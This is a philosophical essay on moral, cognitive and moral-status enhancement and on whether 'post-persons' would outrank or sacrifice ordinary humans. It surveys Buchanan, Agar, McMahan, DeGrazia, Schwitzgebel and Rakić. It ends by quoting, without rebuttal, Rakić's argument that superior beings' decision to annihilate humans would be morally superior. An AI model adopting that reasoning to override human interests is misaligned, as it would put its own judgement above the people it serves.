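# Must morally improved successors keep human values in order to serve human interests?

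## What it means to preserve human values in an improved successor

Philosophers, bioethicists and writers on artificial intelligence have proposed making future agents morally or intellectually better than present humans. The means they discuss range from drugs and genetic changes for existing people to a newly designed species or a machine. A generation that could create agents wiser and kinder than itself, who would eventually run the world, would have to decide what to hold fixed in them and what to leave to their better judgement. If it holds too much fixed, its successors will inherit the faults that made improvement worth having, but if it holds too little fixed, it will have to trust wise and kind strangers to look after people whose concerns they may not share.

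How reasonable that trust would be depends partly on the difference between human values and human interests, which are easy to confuse.

### Interests, values and moral status

A being's interests are what make its life go better or worse for it. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) argues that interests are built from desires and aims, which require something like belief. The Taj Mahal has no desires or aims, so people can keep it in repair but not for its own sake. A dog has interests because it has appetites, urges and simple purposes, and its welfare consists in satisfying them together. Feinberg gives the example of a trustee who manages money left to a dog and must look out for the dog's interests, though the dog need not understand the arrangement.

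Values are what someone cares about and the standards by which they judge lives, actions and outcomes. An agent can serve a being's interests without sharing its values. A good vet doesn't care about the smells that fascinate a dog, but can do the dog more good than another dog could. To do this, the vet needs to know what makes a dog's life go well and have a motive for acting on that knowledge.

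The example has limits, because a person's interests often depend on standards that the person holds. Feinberg imagines someone spreading lies about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, without his ever finding out. He argues that the lies would still injure him, because he has an interest in a good reputation as such, beyond his interest in not being upset. Even a gentle agent might overlook that interest if it saw no point in reputation. Serving humans well therefore seems to require at least understanding human values and being ready to take them into account, even if the agent does not hold them itself. Consent also matters. Nobody objects when a vet vaccinates a struggling dog, but most adults value running their own lives and would have grounds for complaint if treated the same way.

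According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), a being has moral status when its interests matter morally for its own sake. The chapter quotes a fuller account from the philosopher David DeGrazia, in which moral agents have obligations regarding the being, the being has interests, and the obligations are based at least partly on those interests. Most people think ordinary adult humans have higher moral status than other animals, and some philosophers think an even higher status is possible. This ranking affects what people will accept, since many who would never allow a harmful medical experiment on an unwilling human accept one on a monkey. An agent can therefore know exactly what is good for a being and still give it little weight, as many good vets do when they eat meat.

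### Three kinds of improvement

"Better than us" can refer to three changes. Cognitive enhancement improves the ability to focus, think, or take in and process information, as *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* describes it. Moral enhancement makes an agent morally better in judgement, motivation or conduct. Moral status enhancement improves a being's "moral entitlement to benefits and protection against harms" (Rakić 2015, *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*).

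Definitions of moral enhancement differ in scope. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, considers only motives. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one may reasonably expect to leave her with better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. She need not act better, and some of her motives may get worse. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, includes changes to motivation, beliefs, evidence, dispositions, emotions and will, provided that they improve moral behaviour.

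Any one of the three changes can happen without the others. Psychopaths, for example, are often good at working out what other people feel, and they use this skill to manipulate them. Someone who becomes kinder does not obviously gain a stronger claim to be saved when not everyone can be. Rakić disputes this for extreme cases. He thinks a being that always did what it believed right would have a higher moral status than ours. Anyone who treats the three changes as one can conclude that a cleverer being is better, and that a better being matters more, without having argued for either step.

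The border between cognitive and moral enhancement is disputed, however. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. Aversion to a racial group, for instance, is unlike a fear of spiders because it usually rests on false beliefs that education and clearer reasoning can correct. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* goes further and denies that anyone can cleanly separate the two aims, since flourishing as a thinker involves certain moral goods. An obvious objection to Harris is that people can fail to act on what they know through weakness of will, as when they smoke despite knowing it will harm them. This objection works where the agent already knows what is right, but it doesn't refute Harris's point about prejudices that depend on a mistake.

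### Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for moral enhancement in a 2008 paper and enlarged it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The 2008 argument, which Harris quotes in full, has five steps:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to benefit to the same extent.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
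3. In a population the size of the Earth's, a few people are bound to be immoral enough to want to, unless moral enhancement becomes extensive.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is unlikely to be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until someone finds effective means of moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend the first step by comparing a life to a house of cards. A life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, while no single rescue secures them all. The extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Nobody could confer a benefit of that size, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will go on for ever. Harris finds the step absurd and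 cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that chances to save so many people are rare and depend on a threat someone else has made, whereas most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. This reply is probably enough, since the argument only requires that people have more opportunities to harm than to benefit others.

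The later version explains why people handle such power badly. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, argue that technology has extended what people can do far beyond what they spontaneously care about. In *Moral Enhancement*, Savulescu and Persson say that human moral psychology developed in groups of no more than about 150 people. People feel for those close to them, discount the distant future, and feel little responsibility for harm that they merely allow or that they cause jointly with many others. All these weaknesses affect how people respond to climate change. Savulescu and Persson do not expect voting to correct them. The jury theorem, a result about majority decisions, implies that the majority in a very large electorate is almost certain to be right if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, but almost certain to be wrong if common biases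 pull each voter below 50 per cent.

*On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* objects that what matters is whether a disposition is undesirable now and whether anyone can change it, not where it came from. This objection has limited force, because we can observe the failure to act on climate change whatever its evolutionary history.

Persson and Savulescu want more moral education, the traditional remedy, but doubt that it can work fast enough. Moral doctrine has improved, and most people now profess racial equality, but people's conduct has not kept up, and in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s it collapsed very quickly. Moral competence largely dies with the person who has it, whereas scientific knowledge accumulates over generations and goes into devices that people can soon learn to use. Persson and Savulescu therefore call for research into biomedical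 means of strengthening altruism and a sense of justice. As evidence that the sense of justice has a biological basis, they cite twin studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Identical twins closely resembled each other in what they offered and accepted, but fraternal twins did not.

The drug evidence is mixed. In a trust game run by Kosfeld and colleagues, players given a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin entrusted significantly more money to a partner than players given a placebo. A team led by de Dreu later gave oxytocin to people facing dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. These participants were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own, while participants on placebo showed no such difference. Persson and Savulescu accept that oxytocin strengthens attachment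 to an in-group and would have to be combined with reasoning against discrimination. They also admit that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name is practically impossible at present. It also faces a bootstrapping problem, they concede, because the people who would have to apply it wisely are the ones who need it. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they add that they never offered it as a "magic bullet".

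Critics have also attacked the plan's priorities and ethics. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that putting moral enhancement first threatens its development. Persson and Savulescu had already denied wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since it would speed up science that the search for moral enhancers may need. Harris's deeper worry is about freedom, because he holds that there is no virtue in doing what you must. Persson and Savulescu reply that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and that finding cruelty out of the question does not make those people less free.

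This proposal would preserve many of the values of the generation designing its successors. Persson and Savulescu describe it as largely a matter of motivating people to do "what we already believe to be right". But when Harris warns that biomedical treatment might weaken kinship ties, they agree that it would, to the extent that those ties lead to nepotism, and they do not regret it. Many people would count partiality to their own family among their deepest values, so even a plan to make humans more like the best humans involves choosing which human values to keep.

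### Three meanings of "preserve"

In the strictest sense, a successor preserves human values if it holds the same values as humans. But humans disagree, so this definition has to specify whose values count. Douglas notes that people agree little even on which motives are good. Some philosophers put correct reasoning first and others sympathy, and the motive that suits a judge may not suit a parent. A successor could also copy either the values people profess or the ones they act on, and the two successors would be very different if Persson and Savulescu are right about the gap between what people profess and what they do.

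On a looser reading, a successor preserves human values if it gives weight to human interests, whatever else it values. It could have unrecognisable art and no sense of humour and still qualify. But it could also give human interests weight and still override them, as a laboratory that follows animal welfare rules does with the interests of its monkeys when it judges the research more important.

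On the third reading, the successor's values may differ from ours provided they descend from ours by steps, each of which the people at that stage endorsed. Rakić considers a roughly similar gradual route, in which present people or their immediate descendants would themselves become the improved beings. *Weak transhumanism* defends many moderate enhancements in place of one radical change. To spare any single agent a radical change, the proposal measures new enhancements against that agent's own baseline, taken at the age of two or later, and places some enhancements before birth or in early childhood. This protects individuals from losing values they already have, but it does not secure endorsement, because an infant cannot endorse anything.

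Endorsement at every step would not settle the matter either. One generation can approve of its children's values, and the children of the grandchildren's, even if the first generation would have been appalled by the third's. Such a chain has continuity, which is an unbroken series of overlapping memories, aims and concerns, but the connectedness between its two ends, which is how much they share directly, can fade to nothing. Descendants might even come to believe, through steps that everyone approved at the time, that the remaining unenhanced humans hardly matter. They would then preserve human values in the historical sense but fail to give weight to human interests.

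### The component claims

Whether successors must keep human values in order to serve human interests is really several questions. A given case can support one of these claims and count against another:

1. Superiority brings human values with it.
2. Human values are necessary for serving human interests.
3. Human values are sufficient for serving human interests.

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests something close to the first claim: that reason, given some self-interest and an ability to communicate, will by its own logic lead to respect for the interests of more and more others. Persson and Savulescu disagree. They argue that reason and self-interest could just as well lead a traveller to rob and kill an injured stranger in the wilderness, and that reason can extend sympathy from one group to another only if there is some sympathy to extend. If so, a successor's wisdom would not by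 itself ensure that it respects others' interests, and much would depend on what it cares about to begin with.

The second claim depends on what "preserve" means. If a successor preserves human values merely by giving weight to human interests, the claim is nearly trivial, since giving them weight is most of what serving them involves. If the successor must hold the same values as humans, the vet looks like a counterexample, because a vet can serve animals' interests without sharing their values. That counterexample begins to weaken with Feinberg's example of the injured reputation.

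Persson and Savulescu's own argument counts against the third. Present humans have human values if anyone does, and Persson and Savulescu argue that they are well on the way to ruining themselves. The oxytocin experiments also count against it, since strengthening a very human attachment put outsiders at a disadvantage.

All three claims also depend on what "human interests" means. The phrase may refer to the interests of people now alive. Feinberg argues that people have an interest, while alive, in others honouring their wills and promises after they die. A successor who arrives after everyone now alive has died could therefore still serve or fail them. The phrase may instead refer to the interests of the species. Feinberg denies that a species has interests, since it has no beliefs or desires; individual elephants have interests, but "the species elephant cannot". If he is right, anyone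 who appeals to humanity's interest in surviving has to say which individuals would be worse off if humanity died out.

"Human interests" may instead refer to the interests of whoever comes later. Feinberg begins his essay by assuming that the world in five hundred years will contain human beings "very much like us", but that assumption may fail if our successors are improved. Whether they would count as human depends on how one defines the kind to which humans belong. If they do count, their own interests are human interests, and once the last unimproved human has died, they could serve human interests simply by looking after themselves.

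## Beings with a higher moral status than persons

As long as unimproved humans live alongside their successors, it matters how much each group's interests count. If some successors ranked as far above humans in moral status as humans rank above monkeys, even a fair successor might be entitled to experiment on humans as researchers now experiment on monkeys. Bioethicists call these hypothetical beings post-persons and present-day people mere persons. The philosopher Allen Buchanan's article *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) started the dispute about whether post-persons are possible and whether anyone should risk creating them.

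### Buchanan's single threshold

Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. He starts from an account that goes back to Immanuel Kant, on which persons are beings who can reason about what to do and can answer to one another for their conduct. Having this capacity gives them their status, and having more of it does not raise that status. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares the capacity to a driving licence, which gives clumsy and skilful drivers the same rights. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and hardly anyone infers that the best reasoners have the strongest rights. Buchanan therefore expects that boosting a person's reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". The underlying principle, which he calls the moral equality assumption, is that everyone who has the characteristics sufficient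 for being a person has the same moral status.

If he is right, the arrival of enhanced beings would not cancel anyone's rights, because a mere person's rights rest on a capacity that the person would still have. Buchanan does see a different danger, which Gray (2020) describes in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*. Enhanced people might build forms of cooperation too complicated for others to join, just as bridge players can't do much with a partner who knows only the children's card game Go Fish. They might then claim extra rights, or make decisions on behalf of the unenhanced as people now do for those with severe disabilities. Excluding the unenhanced in this way would not imply that they matter less. Exclusion from public life would still be a serious loss, though a much smaller one than losing the right not to be experimented on.

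In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) argues that the exclusion could go further. What people accept as reasoning depends on what is normal in their own form of life, and they already deny personhood to children who can reason a little. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might judge that humans cannot hold a thought long enough to reason at all. They might well see us that way, but Buchanan can reply that humans would not lose their capacity to reason just because newcomers set a harder test for it.

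### Reasons to expect a second threshold

Several philosophers find it too convenient that the only threshold of moral status should be just below ordinary adults. Douglas, whom Neiders quotes, says this would be "a surprising good fortune for humanity". McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, finds the idea "too congenial to be true" and suspects self-interest or conceit. Gray reports Stan Husi's objection that a being can drop out of the rank of persons by losing some amount of rationality, but never rises above that rank by gaining the same amount, or even a hundred times as much.

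The coincidence may be less suspicious than it looks. Only beings who can reason about moral status will ask who has it, so if that ability confers full status, anyone who asks will have it. We therefore can't dismiss Buchanan's threshold merely because it suits us, though this doesn't show that it is the last one.

McMahan imagines supra-persons, his word for post-persons, whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. People usually say that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others. McMahan argues that few believe this literally, since most would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a very large number. Inviolability would then come in degrees, and some beings could have more of it than we do.

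McMahan illustrates this with numbers. Suppose everyone agreed that killing one innocent person is permissible only to save about a thousand others, and that supra-persons lived longer than we do and were capable of greater well-being. He finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could then be permissible to save 950 supra-persons, or 900. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only to save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

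Neiders calls the step to degrees of inviolability invalid because a rule against killing can allow exceptions in emergencies without allowing them more readily for some beings than for others. That is correct, but McMahan is mainly trying to show that a difference in inviolability is coherent, and his example does show this.

It is harder to say what would justify the difference in moral status. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the capacities persons already have would not be enough, so he looks for new ones that might emerge from them, as self-consciousness emerged from capacities found in animals. Supra-persons might have a free will that prior causes do not determine. Many people have thought that this kind of free will sets humans above animals, but humans may lack it. Or supra-persons might directly experience another being's mental states while reflecting on them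 from their own point of view. McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing. Direct access to other minds would plausibly make someone a better moral agent, but that would not show that she has a higher moral status, just as steady hands make someone a better surgeon without giving her a stronger claim to be rescued.

### Agar's argument from the ranks we know

Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues first that post-persons are possible and then that it would be wrong to create them. He borrows a distinction from Douglas between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities changes a being's status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones could. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish.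 Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal and still get the same lessons, but a student who improves enough moves up. If every human above the minimum for personhood likewise belongs in the same class, then all human persons can be equal in status even if there is a higher class that no human has reached.

Buchanan had asked why, if there is a higher status, nobody can describe what would qualify a being for it. Agar answers that this is just what we should expect. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result about the limits of arithmetic, can work through the key steps of the proof. In the same way, anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do some of it, however haltingly, and would therefore already be a post-person. Agar suggests deferring to the judgement of cleverer beings, as he defers to better mathematicians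 who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. Since no such beings are available to ask, he tries to predict what they would say:

1. The abilities that make up practical reasoning have no upper limit, just as mathematical ability has none.
2. Within the range of mental powers that we know, there are already three ranks: rocks, which have zero status; sentient non-persons such as sheep; and persons.
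3. The range of possible powers above ours is vast, so it is unlikely to contain no further rank.
4. Beings without our limits would therefore probably recognise a rank above persons.

Agar calls this a moderately strong inductive argument. He thinks it is stronger than the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, because that argument starts from a single planet and his starts from three ranks.

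Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, object to nearly every part of Agar's inductive argument. They say that rocks shouldn't count as evidence, because a thing with "zero moral status" simply lacks moral status, and without rocks only two ranks remain. They also say the argument lacks the usual form of an induction. People infer from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is another event of the same type, whereas Agar infers from two known types of status to a third type that nobody has observed or can describe. In their view, the comparison with extraterrestrial life fails too. Astronomers have only a small sample in one planet, but they also know a good deal about the conditions that life needs and how widely those conditions could occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how thinking better would raise a being's status.

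The ranks also don't form a single scale, since sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, while persons rank above sheep because they can reason and answer for what they do. Neiders, drawing on commentaries by Hauskeller and Wasserman, concludes that at most this pattern would support a higher rank for beings with a completely new kind of ability, not for beings with more of an ability that persons already have. Neiders also doubts that we could defer to post-persons as students defer to teachers, since a student can in principle come to understand what the teacher knows, and it is unclear how we would recognise a sincere moral superior.

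These objections leave the induction with very little force. Mihailov and Dragomir even offer some evidence against its conclusion, noting that recent moral progress has mostly extended equal protection to more beings and has not created new ranks above the old ones. But the failure of Agar's argument leaves the probability of post-persons unknown rather than low. Someone who agrees with Agar that even a moderate chance of a terrible outcome calls for caution may not be much reassured.

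The philosopher Michael Hauskeller raises a more basic doubt. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks have no status because they cannot feel or think, so nothing we do to them hurts them. If that is all status amounts to, there is no separate ranking in which enhanced beings could be placed above persons. Someone who believes that enhanced beings deserve more has to name the capacity and explain which acts it makes wrong. Gray bases moral status on vulnerability and reaches the opposite conclusion from Agar. Radically enhanced beings who could dampen their pain and choose their moods would be less vulnerable than we are, so on Gray's account their status would be lower than ours. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why people born unable to feel pain do not have a weaker claim on others than the rest of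 us.

### What losing the top rank would cost

Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat mere persons exactly as mere persons deserve, and he argues that mere persons would suffer anyway. His argument therefore does not depend on the common worry that superior beings would abuse their power.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of occasion for sacrificing someone. In a supreme emergency, sacrificing a few is the only way to save a great many from serious harm. His example, which follows McMahan's discussion, is sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Such emergencies are rare, so mere persons might not lose much by becoming the preferred victims in them. A supreme opportunity arises when a sacrifice would secure a great benefit, and such opportunities are common. For example, humans eat animals because meat is tasty and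 nourishing, and run painful and lethal experiments on them to learn about human diseases.

At present nobody may sacrifice a person for this sort of reason. Strict rules protect human subjects in medical research, even where looser rules would bring large benefits. Agar sees two possible explanations. Persons may be protected because they have the capacity for practical reason, which they would keep if post-persons existed. Or they may be protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved, which they would lose as soon as post-persons existed. Agar favours the second explanation because it fits other familiar cases. People may feed carrots to rabbits, and most people accept experiments on rhesus monkeys that might help human patients, so it seems permissible to use beings of lower status for the sake of those with higher status.

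This is the weakest step in the argument, because the same cases fit the other explanation equally well. Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings who benefit from them, but they also lack practical reason. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a being that has practical reason and yet ranks below someone else, and no such being is known. A defender of Buchanan can accept everything Agar says about rabbits and monkeys and still hold that anyone who can reason and answer for their conduct must not be used as a research subject.

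If Agar is right that post-persons would have a higher moral status than mere persons, however, they could be justified in sacrificing us for their own benefit. Monkeys are useful in research because they are closely related to us, and mere persons might be ideal subjects for research into the diseases of post-persons for the same reason. Agar adds that super-intelligent beings would probably find uses for human bodies and brains that we cannot think of. He does not expect mere persons to be compensated. Monkeys have contributed a lot to research on Parkinson's disease, but a doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list would meet fierce opposition. He therefore describes post-persons as "morally needy" beings, whose needs would rightly take precedence over ours once they existed. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, and if we don't, those needs will never arise.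 Mere persons who were sacrificed could reasonably complain about whoever had created post-persons, though not about the post-persons themselves.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. He points out that Agar bases his evidence about compensation on how humans actually treat animals, which is often unjust, while assuming that post-persons would never be unjust. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only as morality allows. Animals would not obviously be worse off in that world than in one without humans, since morality might require generous compensation for any harm. Without a view about how much compensation is due, Agar cannot say that mere persons would lose overall.

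Douglas's other objection holds even if they would. He imagines a god-like observer considering a world with all of today's animals and no persons. Creating persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not at all clear that creating them would be wrong. The same might be true of creating post-persons. If existing people became post-persons and remained the same individuals, they would gain too, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify.

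Douglas also thinks that Buchanan has failed to rule out either the possibility of higher status or the harm it would do to ordinary humans. He thinks a better answer to the objection is that even if ordinary humans became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of this immunity across all beings would not have to get worse. That answer may be fair to all beings counted together, but it does little to show whether a successor would serve human interests, because it allows post-persons to gain while we lose.

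### How a mere person can lose with equal status

DeGrazia, who also took part in the dispute, offers two models of moral status. Buchanan favours the Respect Model, a name that Terrill (2021) adopts from DeGrazia in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*. On this model, persons share a status above that of all sentient non-persons because they can reason and hold one another accountable. On the Interests Model, every being that can feel has the same moral status, and only differences in what each has at stake justify treating them differently. If a lifeboat will sink unless somebody throws out either a dog or a human, the dog should go. A supporter of the Respect Model can explain this by the human's higher status, and a supporter of the Interests Model by how much more the human would lose by dying.

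DeGrazia argues that anyone who accepts the Respect Model should expect there to be a moral status above that of persons. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite visitors, but people still rank adults above dogs because the gap is so large. Post-persons who were almost always impartial and hardly ever weak-willed could rank themselves above us for the same reason. An obvious reply is that post-persons could reason with us about what we should have done, whereas nobody can reason with a dog about whether it should have bitten someone. If so, humans differ from dogs in kind but may differ from post-persons only in degree.

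Terrill makes the stronger claim that holders of the Respect Model must rank post-persons above persons. He reserves full moral status for beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities, and argues that once post-persons exist, mere persons will count as having only rudimentary ones. This argument works only if "sophisticated" means sophisticated compared with the other beings that exist. Buchanan's test is whether someone can reason and be accountable, and the existence of better reasoners does not change whether persons pass it.

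DeGrazia tentatively prefers the Interests Model, and mentions as one attraction that it does not place post-persons above us. But equal status protects mere persons less than one might hope. In an example with invented numbers, a rescuer at a burning building can reach only one of two people, a mere person or a post-person. Each further year of life counts as one unit of good for whoever lives it. The last column of the table multiplies the post-person's units by three to reflect higher status.

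| Years each would lose by dying | Equal claims for all above a threshold | Equal weight for equal interests | Triple weight for the post-person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere person 40, post-person 400 | Toss a coin | Save the post-person (400 to 40) | Save the post-person (1,200 to 40) |
| Mere person 40, post-person 40 | Toss a coin | Toss a coin (40 to 40) | Save the post-person (120 to 40) |
| Mere person 40, post-person 20 | Toss a coin | Save the mere person (40 to 20) | Save the post-person (60 to 40) |

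Under the equal-interests rule, a rescuer saves a post-person with 400 years to lose and lets a mere person die, even though a year of either life counts equally. It would take eleven mere persons with 40 years left each to outweigh the post-person, or thirty-one if the post-person's years counted triple. If all persons have equal claims and the rescuer saves the larger group, two mere persons would be enough.

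In the other two rows, higher status itself makes a difference, because the post-person wins with no more to lose than the mere person, or even with less. How much mere persons have to fear from the Interests Model therefore depends on how much longer and richer the lives of post-persons would be. Douglas made this point in reply to DeGrazia, arguing that dramatically enhanced beings would probably have more and stronger interests than ours, and that it isn't clear why losing to those interests would be any better for us than losing to a higher moral status. Sparrow likewise notes that stronger claims for such beings follow almost directly from any account based on interests, and that many applied ethicists hold such accounts.

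A rescue is the mildest test, since the rescuer does not harm the person left behind. Someone who holds that persons have a right not to be killed can accept rescuing the post-person instead of the person, and still forbid killing a mere person for organs that would save a post-person. A utilitarian who simply adds up interests has no such prohibition. The person would lose 40 years of life and the post-person would gain 400, so the killing would be right unless its side effects were bad enough. The Interests Model could include a separate rule against killing, but that rule would need a basis other than equal weight for equal interests.

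### Schwitzgebel's routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks the same question about artificial minds as well as enhanced humans. He first considers a being that has much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or the capacity for friendship and creative work. Buchanan's difficulty applies here too, because we do not give extra moral consideration to people who feel more joy and suffering than their even-tempered neighbours, or to people who are unusually rational. Schwitzgebel thinks a being could overcome this difficulty only if it had so much more that it differed from us in kind, or if it had enough to deserve greater weight in practice while its formal status stayed equal to ours. The post-person with 400 years to lose is an example of the second possibility.

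A being might also have some property that we entirely lack and cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel observes that if moral standing depends on several different features, nothing guarantees that humans have all of them. This is more modest than Agar's claim that such a property probably exists, and much easier to defend. Anyone who thinks moral standing depends on only one thing, such as pleasure or practical reasoning, can reject the possibility outright.

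His remaining route requires no superior capacity. Equality between persons presupposes that we can count them, but future AI persons, if there ever are any, might overlap, merge, divide or back themselves up. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge again, wholly or in part. There may be no determinate answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person or to a hundred.

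In the burning building, if all persons have equal claims and the rescuer saves the larger group, the monster could ensure its own rescue by splitting during the fire. Under the equal-interests rule, the result depends on what the copies would lose. If they were all going to merge the next morning, the monster might lose very little from the deaths of ninety-nine of them, but if each would have gone on to live a separate life, the loss would be almost as great as that of ninety-nine ordinary deaths. Schwitzgebel thinks we would need new principles for such cases, and that we might treat the monster as one person for some purposes and give it greater weight for others.

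### Being allowed to sacrifice humans and wanting to

Even if post-persons were entitled to sacrifice us, they might not do it. Many vegetarians think eating meat is permissible but don't want to do it, and some people spend their savings on sick horses though they have no duty to. Agar assumes that post-persons would respect our entitlements, but that only implies that they wouldn't harm us in ways they aren't entitled to. To conclude that they would experiment on us, he must also assume that they would want the benefits of the experiments more than they care about us.

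Sparrow thinks the most important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice our interests, whether or not they were entitled to. He expects that they would, because humans abuse animals far more than the animals' lower status could justify. Rakić expects post-persons who were also morally better than us to be even less willing than we are to wipe out beings of lower status, and Crutchfield thinks such beings would serve our interests. All three predictions are about character, but a being's moral status is poor evidence of its character. A being could qualify for a higher status through a new form of reasoning, or through pleasures we cannot imagine, and be devoted to humans, bored by them, or hardly aware of them.

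## The argument that we have a duty to create morally better beings

Rakić argues that good character is part of what qualifies a being for moral status. If he is right, moral status would be better evidence of character. Agar warns against creating post-persons, but Rakić concludes that we have a duty to create them, provided that they are morally enhanced. He holds that we would have this duty even if they went on to annihilate us.

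### The gap between judgement and conduct

Most people know roughly how they ought to behave but often don't do it. Rakić uses himself as the example. "Mere Vojin" gets on a bus with one free seat and takes it just before a woman who is nine months pregnant can, because he is tired and ignores what he owes her. Rakić doesn't think this makes him a sociopath. But if he then bragged about how fast he had been, something would be badly wrong with his moral sense.

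Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, objects to Harris's reliance on cognitive enhancement by citing *akrasia*, which is acting against one's own judgement through weakness of will.

As Rakić mostly uses the term, moral enhancement narrows the gap by strengthening an agent's motivation to do what it believes is right. He thinks that closing the gap completely would produce a new kind of being, and so he arrives at three ranks:

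1. Sentient non-persons cannot reason about what to do, morally or otherwise.
2. Mere persons can reason morally but sometimes fail to act on their reasoning.
3. Post-persons can reason morally and always act on their reasoning.

Everyone can imagine always doing what they think they should, so this gives him an answer to Agar's claim that we cannot describe what would make a being a post-person.

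It is less clear that such a being would deserve a rank of its own. Strength of will, like reasoning ability, already varies among people without giving anyone a better claim to be rescued from a fire. Rakić replies that someone unwilling to do what she knows is right is incapable of moral action at that moment, so a being who never fails in this way differs from us in kind. But the man on the bus could have left the seat free, which is why we blame him for taking it.

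### Why post-persons might spare us

Rakić first argues inductively, claiming only that his conclusion is probable. Humans have scruples about wiping out at least some species that they rank below themselves. They would be more reluctant to exterminate chimpanzees or dogs than cockroaches, and they accept medical experiments on rats more readily than the slaughter of animals for fur or ivory. Morally enhanced post-persons should have stronger scruples than humans do, so they would be even less likely to wipe humans out.

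These examples offer only limited reassurance. Our scruples depend heavily on the species, and we do not know whether post-persons would see us as we see chimpanzees or as we see cockroaches. Scruples about extinction also do little to protect individuals, since people who would hate to see rhesus monkeys die out still accept experiments on them. Rakić himself does not rule out that post-persons would sacrifice some of us in an emergency or for a large enough benefit. So even if the argument succeeds, humanity could survive while some humans were used in experiments. And closing the gap between judgement and conduct protects us only if post-persons believe that killing us is wrong, because if they believed they ought to kill us, weakness of will would not stop them.

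Rakić adds that post-persons would owe their existence to our decision to create them, and would probably infer that they had an additional duty to respect our rights. This reason has no parallel in our treatment of animals. Harris disagreed with him about this in conversation. Rakić considers the case of a woman conceived through rape who does not feel indebted to her mother for her existence. He answers that her mother did not decide to create her, whereas we would have decided to create post-persons.

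That answer may not be enough, because many people whose parents did choose to have them would deny owing their parents anything just for existing, though they are grateful for years of care. Gratitude also tends to depend on the benefactor's motives. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) recommend creating post-persons so that humanity can escape both extinction and totalitarian rule. Beings who learned that humans had made them to solve a human problem might feel less grateful than Rakić hopes.

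Gratitude is one reason Rakić insists that moral enhancement be voluntary. He expects post-persons to feel less bound to spare their makers if the makers had been forced into the decision. He also holds that free will is essential to moral agency, so beings who became post-persons under coercion would have diminished standing.

In *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2021) propose that people should receive moral enhancement unless they opt out. Those who opt out might lose tax reductions, retirement benefits and housing allowances, and would be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs. Rakić and Ćirković deny that this is coercion, since people who refuse could form associations with like-minded people. But someone who could not afford to lose retirement benefits would probably disagree.

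### The deductive argument

Rakić also offers an argument that he regards as a proof, and it is meant to hold even if post-persons turn against us:

1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
2. Post-persons, as Rakić defines them, are morally enhanced.
3. So post-persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
4. If we care about morality, we should accept what post-persons judge to be morally preferable, and act on it.
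5. So if post-persons decided to annihilate mere persons, their decision would "by necessity" be morally superior to our wish to go on existing.
6. We are morally obliged to improve our moral judgements, so we have a duty to create morally enhanced post-persons.

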